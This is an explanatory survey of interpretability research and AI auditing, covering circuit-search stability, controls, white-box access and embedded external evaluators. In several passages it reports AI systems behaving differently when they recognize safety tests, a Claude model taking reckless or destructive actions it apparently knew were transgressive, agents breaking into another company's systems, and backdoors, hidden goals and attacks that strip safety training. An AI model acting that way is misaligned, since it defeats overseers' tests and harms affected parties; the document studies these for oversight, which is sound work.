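Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested whether an automatic search finds the same circuit twice in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They used variants of attribution patching to score the connections in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, making a verb agree with its subject and choosing a later year. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original examples at random, with repeats allowed (bootstrapping). They compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one.

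The average overlap was only 0.561. It was 0.790 with newly generated examples and 0.799 with reworded prompts, though the last figure excludes the verb task. Much of the instability arises before the search assembles a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of each connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean when the effect was measured exactly, and often exceeded the mean when it was estimated from gradients.

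The search settings matter too. In the Llama model trained to follow instructions, two variants of the method found circuits for the name task with an overlap of 0.071. The circuits had only 6 and 9 connections, so they shared one connection out of 14. Both disagreed with the full model on 69 percent of inputs. Because these circuits explain so little, their instability isn't strong evidence against a circuit that people have tested by hand, such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues also point out that their results can't show how much of the variation is noise, which more data would reduce, and how much would remain because several circuits are equally good.

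### Unstated assumptions

A test score supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) urge researchers to state these assumptions and list three for activation patching: the chosen parts include every pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. A large patching effect does not confirm that any of these assumptions holds.

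Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often assume that the dictionary recovers the model's own basic features. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 result that casts doubt on this. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four didn't mention them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so to some extent. In a wider sample of 30 papers, Lin and Liu again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers relied on a score in this way, depending on how disagreements between two readers were settled.

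The wider figures are weak evidence. The readers saw only abstracts and details such as the title and year, so they couldn't have found a dedicated section. Lin and Liu also picked the ten papers by hand, and they say the results are not estimates for the whole field. They are also harsh on Wang and colleagues in listing the completeness of the name circuit as an unstated assumption, since the team tested it and reported that the circuit falls short.

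### Controls and the errors they catch

**Random networks** show whether a result depends on training. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks of the same design with random weights. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Randomizing everything except the stored lists for the tokens, as in the place-name experiment, tests what the trained layers add.

**Adding random directions of the same length** tests whether any change of that size would have a similar effect. In the small network, adding (1, 1) to the activations for (0,1) changes y from 1 to 0. But adding a random direction of the same length changes y by about 2 on average, so a change of 1 is unremarkable by itself. The evidence is that y became 0, as the researcher predicted. Lindsey used this control in the experiments with injected thoughts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends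 a related control, randomly rotating all the activations of a layer.

**Held-out inputs** are examples that researchers did not use to find a direction or circuit. Testing on them can expose an explanation that fits only the original data. The test is stricter if the held-out inputs differ in kind from the original ones, as when Grant and colleagues learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. New contexts can also reveal a change that had no visible effect in the old ones.

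Researchers can try **several replacement values**, as with zero and mean ablation of h2, to see whether an effect comes from the lost information or from the number inserted in its place. Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the strength of a corruption, because the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise.

**Error bars** show when a result depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling the result stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and their own average was only 0.561.

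None of these controls can distinguish between the two circuits in the network with a copied unit, because exchanging h2 and h3 leaves that network unchanged. A researcher has to think of the rival explanation and find an intervention for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

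## Does full access make a network easy to understand?

A researcher can have complete access to a system and still not find out how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood. They checked whether the methods revealed what electrical engineering students learn about such chips.

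### Studying a chip like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch, either on or off. That team used the wiring to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

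Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the chip as an animal and each game as one of its behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the first ten seconds of each.

Engineers explain the chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers in its arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording judged each method by whether it brought them closer to this explanation.

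They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They call this removal, but they did it by forcing each transistor permanently on, which is closer to clamping a unit than to ablating it.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Brown (2014) had imagined a similar mistake in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that the video card is necessary for video, which is true but doesn't explain how a computer works.

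The other methods also found real patterns without explaining the chip:

- **Recording single transistors.** Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting that brightness.
- **Sorting transistors by their wiring.** An algorithm found several "types", including transistors that store information. But the chip has only one physical type, and the groups didn't reveal what the chip computes.
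- **Averaging activity over regions.** The averages had rhythms much like those of a brain, but on the chip these are by-products of the computation.
- **Predicting one region's activity from another's past.** This correctly suggested that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results collect. During Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction.
- **Reducing all activity to six patterns.** Some of them matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist still says little about how the chip processes information.

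Jonas and Kording already had complete data on the chip, so more data would not have helped much. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

### Would network researchers have done better?

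Jonas and Kording used only the games because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to perform one mental operation in isolation. Network researchers design their own inputs. If they were studying the chip, they could run two short programs that differ only in one of the numbers to be added, copy a transistor's state from one run to the other, and check whether the sum changes. This method, called activation patching, would probably lead them to the adder, because the runs are otherwise identical. Wang and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to find the name circuit in GPT-2 small. They also measured changes in the logits, which can reveal partial effects that don't show up when the only test is whether a game draws its first frame.

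Researchers can compute gradients for every unit in a network, but gradients would be of little use on the chip because its switches are either on or off. The study therefore doesn't test two of the most productive methods in network research.

In other ways the chip is easier to understand than a trained network, because a small team designed it in separate modules, each with a name and a clear job. Nobody designed the internal organization of a trained network, and it may not have separate modules. The methods that the study did test have also misled network researchers. Morcos and colleagues found that image-network units with a strong preference for one class were no more important than others, much as the transistors "tuned" to brightness had no direct role in setting it. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on recordings and single removals, but only weak evidence against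 the whole set of methods.

Jonas and Kording also propose testing new methods on chips, because researchers can compare the results with how the chip actually works. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend testing network research methods on artificial tasks and small models whose circuits are known in advance.

### A network may have no short description

Better methods might not be enough if no compact explanation exists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) consider this possibility in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Code for training a network to recognize objects can fit in fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain as briefly how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

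Lillicrap and Kording compare this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No known set of rules short enough to write down makes a Go player unbeatable, and any short list leaves out much that would improve their play. They expect object recognition to be more like Go because the knowledge it requires comes from a complicated world. For example, nobody could derive from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They also cite research in which networks trained on ImageNet could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person reading those numbers would still not understand the network.

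They conclude that, for now, people understand a network best through its architecture, its learning rule and the objective it was trained for. These can be described briefly, unlike the training data, which determine the rest of the network. They leave open the possibility that researchers may one day find an intermediate language in which people could write a capable network without training it. Researchers have done this for one small part of a network, by making the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by hand.

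The argument gives a good reason to expect a complete description of a network to be long, but a long description can still be readable. Nobody can reduce an encyclopedia to a page, yet a reader can understand any entry and how to find it alphabetically. Similarly, a language model holds an enormous number of facts, but there may be a short explanation of how it looks them up. The algorithm for addition around a circle shows that simple tasks can have short explanations, as Lillicrap and Kording would predict.

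Knowing the training recipe also leaves important questions open. Two networks trained with the same code can differ because someone put a backdoor in the data for one of them. An auditor may also have only the finished weights. Some researchers do follow the advice to study learning. They compare copies of a network saved during training to see when its abilities and internal mechanisms appear, an approach Barez and colleagues call developmental interpretability.

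### The case for optimism

In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained why he was more hopeful. Once he and his colleagues knew what individual units did, they could read algorithms off the weights, and they understood some pieces well enough to write the weights by hand. He was also struck that networks with different architectures and training data develop many of the same features, and even the same circuits, so what researchers learn from one network may save them work on the next.

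He agreed that scale was the main weakness of this approach. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. But he thought larger models might be easier to understand in some respects. Recurring patterns could cut the work by a factor of ten or more, because one description can cover, for example, a whole family of rotated curve detectors. If the stakes were high enough, society might also pay large numbers of people to examine a network. And researchers could build on their understanding of small circuits to study larger structures, as biologists study tissues as well as cells.

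In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for an electric current delivered to certain regions of their brains. The optimists also argue that if researchers could discover something so useful with crude electrodes and no wiring diagram, people with full access to a network should be able to do far better. But finding a place where a current acts as a reward is much easier than explaining how the brain computes what is rewarding, so the result is stronger evidence that researchers can influence networks than that they can understand them.

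### The dispute over "white boxes"

In 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in an essay, "AI is easy to control", that AIs are white boxes and human brains are black boxes. Anyone with an AI's weights can easily read and change every number in it. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied by asking why a language model that reliably answers a certain prompt with "apple" doesn't say "banana". Byrnes thought that a satisfying answer might take decades of work. He also suggested that everyone stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", because different fields define them differently.

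Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program. A programmer who receives a huge compiled program without its source code or documentation can inspect every bit and run it one step at a time, but few programmers would say that this was enough to understand it. Full access to a network makes each experiment easy to run, but researchers still have to know which experiment to run and what the result means.

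Belrose's best answer is that "white box" was a claim about access, not understanding. In a comment on Byrnes's post, she explains that developers directly update an AI's circuitry with white-box optimizers. Backpropagation computes how to change every weight to get more of the behaviour they want, whether or not anybody knows what the weights do. Parents and teachers can't do this to a human brain. Developers can also stop an AI's reasoning at any point or return it to an earlier state.

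Suppose a developer wants the small network to output 1 instead of 0 for (1,1), and trains only its two output weights. Training on that input alone ends with weights of 1.4 and −1.8, the same result as a ROME edit that ignores the network's other inputs. The developer gets the intended output without knowing what h1 or h2 detects, but the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) also rise. Training on all four inputs ends with weights of 1 and −1, which give the intended output for (1,1) and leave the other three outputs unchanged.

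Training on every possible input is easy when there are only four. The disagreement is about systems for which nobody can list the inputs that matter or reliably judge the outputs. Sam Marks, in another comment on the post, accepts that white-box access is an advantage over working with humans. But he worries that training on people's judgments could teach a very capable AI to produce work that looks good to them but contains errors they can't see. An optimizer can't correct for that, because the developer has given it the wrong target. Inspecting the network's internals might reveal the problem, but only if somebody can interpret them.

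Byrnes now looks too pessimistic about the "apple" and "banana" question for some prompts. Kaj Sotala objected at the time that researchers could have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions within a decade. Less than two years later, Anthropic's attribution graph for the prompt about Dallas provided a good partial explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Austin", though the method worked that well for only a minority of prompts.

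Another reason for caution is that understanding a network takes time. What developers learn about its weaknesses may help them build a more capable network before anyone knows how to make the current one safe.

### What researchers have explained since 2021

Researchers have moved well beyond 50,000 parameters, but mostly by accepting less complete explanations:

| Work | What it explains | How completely |
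|---|---|---|
| Cammarata and colleagues, 2021 | Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | Well enough to write the weights by hand |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | How GPT-2 small chooses between two names | 26 heads produce 87% of the logit difference; the MLPs remain unexplained |
| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Addition in a one-layer transformer | The main algorithm, confirmed by removing its frequencies |
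| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Single answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026 | Division of a 67-million-parameter language model into subcomponents | The necessary parts predict text as well as the model did after 8 to 12% of its training |

The name circuit shows how much the standard has changed. Its 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small each have four tables of 768 × 64 weights, for a total of about 5.1 million weights, a hundred times Olah's figure. Wang and colleagues explained what these heads do on one type of sentence, but they could not have written the weights by hand, and the heads may do other things in other texts.

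Even in small networks, a careful explanation may not be final. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies in which three teams, all able to read every weight, examined networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes addition on a clock. In 2023, the first team proposed an algorithm to explain how the networks solved the task. In 2024, the second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, the third team found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that covers both.

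Large models add further difficulties. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, which replace MLPs in attribution graphs, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Many newer models also have experts, sometimes 256 or more per layer. Patching an activation can change which experts the later layers select, making it harder to tell whether the answer changed because of the patched information or because different experts ran.

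In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with finding interpretable features and circuits and with changing models' behaviour in targeted ways. But they conclude that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation, often fail on unfamiliar kinds of input and are hard to apply to the most capable models. They add that researchers have largely assumed, rather than tested, that understanding a model makes it safer. They therefore recommend using these methods alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards.

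### Complete understanding or practical use?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation of a network. Barez and colleagues call this aim ambitious interpretability. They contrast it with pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a practical safety problem and uses any method that helps solve it, including methods that don't examine the model's internals.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are an example of the pragmatic approach. The model behaved differently when it recognized signs of a safety test, which made the results hard to interpret. The researchers found a direction that suppressed this awareness and retested the model with it applied, without needing to explain the whole mechanism. In another project, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Because they knew the goal, they could compare the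 teams' methods. Such tasks quickly show whether a method helps, whereas a plausible circuit diagram can go unchallenged for years.

Pragmatists also argue against waiting for full explanations of the largest models. Such explanations may never be feasible, and the researchers pursuing them could instead be improving safeguards that work now.

Supporters of complete explanations reply that a partial one can't rule out problems in the parts it doesn't cover. If researchers examine 30 percent of a model's computation and find no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70 percent. Tools built without an explanation can also fail without warning. For example, a steering direction found on one set of examples often works less well on others. Leo Gao, whose team trained the transformers with few connections, proposes working toward complete explanations in stages. Researchers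 would first meet fairly loose tests of whether their features and circuits are faithful to the model, then make the tests stricter. Gao also says that current tools fall far short of the coverage and robustness that complete understanding would require.

Olah had already described less ambitious goals in the 2021 interview. If researchers can't understand an entire system, they might understand the part that shows whether it is manipulating someone right now. If they can't do that either, they might still catch some problems, which would give developers a chance to start again and society a better idea of how common such problems are.

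How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on what they want to claim. One confirmed discovery is enough to show that a model has a fault, and partial tools have already produced some. Researchers investigating the odd Russian replies of an early Claude Opus 4.6 found faulty training data, using explanations that were often wrong in their details. To show that a model has no hidden goal or backdoor, researchers would have to explain everything it could compute, and no explanation of a large model comes close. Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state how much of the model was examined. For example, a report could say that researchers found no deception circuit among the components with the highest attribution scores, rather than that none exists.

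## Who can run these experiments on the most capable models?

Anyone with enough hardware can run all these experiments on a model whose weights are public. But the developers of the most capable models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access only to the output. So outsiders used open models instead of Claude when they tried to repeat Anthropic's experiments with injected thoughts and the Jacobian lens.

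### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, in which a user sees only outputs, from white-box access, in which the user has the weights and everything computed from them. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets a user run any process on a model through an interface without being able to copy its weights. This is what each level allows:

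| Operation | Text output only | Output probabilities | Interface to activations | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt and comparing outputs | yes | yes, with finer measurements | yes | yes |
| Recording | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ablation, patching, clamping and steering | no | no | yes | yes |
| Taking gradients | no | rough estimates for the input, from many queries | if the interface runs backward passes | yes |
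| Reading weights | no | no | only what the owner allows | yes |
| Editing weights | no | no | only what the owner allows | yes |

Output probabilities make measurements more precise but don't give access to the network's internals. In the small network, someone who sees y can tell an output of 1 from an output of 2, but someone who sees only whether y is above 0.5 can't. Neither can tell whether the network uses h2 or an exact copy of it, because the output is the same either way. Companies sometimes let customers change weights without seeing them, as OpenAI did when it offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5.

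### How far open models lag behind

The research group Epoch AI regularly estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, the latest general estimate. The group puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, where a model's internals may matter most to an auditor, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

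The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could arise because outside companies that host open models run them less well than the models' developers do.

Many researchers work on models far behind even the best open ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. Better open models were available, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hardware and engineering difficulties were part of the reason.

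The hardware demands have grown since then. NVIDIA's *Models*, a catalogue of models that customers can run, includes the downloadable Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill 70 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Recorded activations would need additional memory. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the number of processors to 18, but rounding the weights this way also changes the activations, so any results describe the compressed model.

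A model that uses only some of its experts for each token still has to keep all of them in memory, because the next token may use different ones. NVIDIA lists Mistral Large 4 with a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time.

### Sending the experiment to the model

A shared service can spare researchers this expense. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a software library, NNsight, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that run a researcher's experiment on a model somebody else has loaded:

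1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes activations at chosen points in the model.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It converts the code into a graph of operations, with links to the points in the model where they apply.
3. NNsight sends the graph to the server, which runs the model and carries out the added operations along the way.
4. The server returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

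In one example, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and held the activations of three MLP units in one layer at 10. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth". A single setting determines whether the same code runs on a local computer or on NDIF. The code can also compute gradients and update weights.

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, and large recordings don't have to leave the server if the researcher needs only a summary. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and researchers can use it for free. In 2024, it could split Llama 3.1 405B, then the leading open-weight model, across many processors. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters.

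NDIF provides the hardware to run experiments on open models, but it doesn't give researchers access to closed ones. A company could offer a similar interface to its closed model. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access de facto white-box.

### What Anthropic has examined before release

Developers have full access to their own models, and Anthropic has described how it uses this access in the system cards it publishes with new models. Researchers often ask whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognizes them as tests. To investigate this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested and ran the tests again.

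Anthropic (2026) repeated the experiment for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February. The main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that suppressing the representations led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than the ordinary tests suggest. Or it may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case suppressing that check removes a safeguard that is also present in ordinary use. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. He also reports that the steering made the model talk less about being tested but seemed to have little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. If so, the retest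 doesn't show how the model would behave if it took the situation to be real.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used recordings more widely. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that model's system card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that mattered most to a given output. Their labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, adds that an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged transcripts using features for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

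In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If the model didn't mention this, it would be hard to learn from its text alone. But the information may have been present without affecting the actions, and only an intervention could show whether it did affect them.

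The developer produced all of these findings, and outsiders have had to judge them mostly from documents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated how often that model recognized tests. It also notes that the models used to judge the results came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe, and nobody could settle the dispute from the published card.

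When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR could use these to check Anthropic's reasoning, but not to repeat an experiment on the model's activations.

### Do auditors need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, because a finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none. An auditor who can only send prompts and read outputs is unlikely to guess the trigger for a backdoor. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

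An auditor who has a model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. This works so much better than guessing that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further. Researchers who did this with a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training, which shows that the safety training had left the dangerous abilities in place.

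Casper and colleagues give a less convincing example of what interpretability could add. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. They say that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample answers. That is true only if the information is absent from the activations, and a classifier's failure to find it doesn't prove it is absent.

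Access to the model alone is also not enough. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, documentation and results of internal tests, which the weights don't contain. Three members of the team worked at Apollo Research, which does such evaluations and would benefit from greater access, though this doesn't affect the technical arguments.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Auditors can use the same tests on models of any design, repeat them easily and observe the behaviour that users would encounter. The last advantage is weaker for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Setting this minimum still allows deeper access where the risks are greater.

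The main objection to deeper access is that someone could steal the model or learn how to build a similar one. Hiding the weights behind an interface doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose an interface to the small network reveals only h1, h2 and y. The input (0,1) gives 1, 0 and 1, so the weight from h1 to the output must be 1. The input (1,1) gives 2, 1 and 0, so the weight from h2 must be −2. With enough recordings, an attacker can solve for the weights of a much larger layer in the same way. The owner therefore has to limit which recordings the interface returns, as well as hide the weights.

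Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, and the developer could then run them on the real one. Or auditors could work at the company's offices, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. They could also be bound by confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as financial auditors already are. The researchers add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit them.

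### What outside evaluators had been granted by late 2026

Most outside testers used to get a model shortly before release, though OpenAI gave some secure access to early versions of GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risks also depend on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo cites an incident that arose much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

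After that incident, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and would pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

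On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and names four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects in more detail.

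| Organization | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, unfinished versions, training data and records |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Interpretability researchers embedded at OpenAI, working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
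| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Output from versions saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

Only Goodfire's project centres on the kind of experiment described in earlier sections. The announced terms for Apollo and METR emphasize prompting unfinished models and reading records. This work can reveal a great deal about training, but it doesn't require access to activations. Goodfire also has the least independent role of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

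He considers all four organizations good choices but says the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

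The companies and evaluators have also argued over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

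Under Apollo's agreement, for example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.
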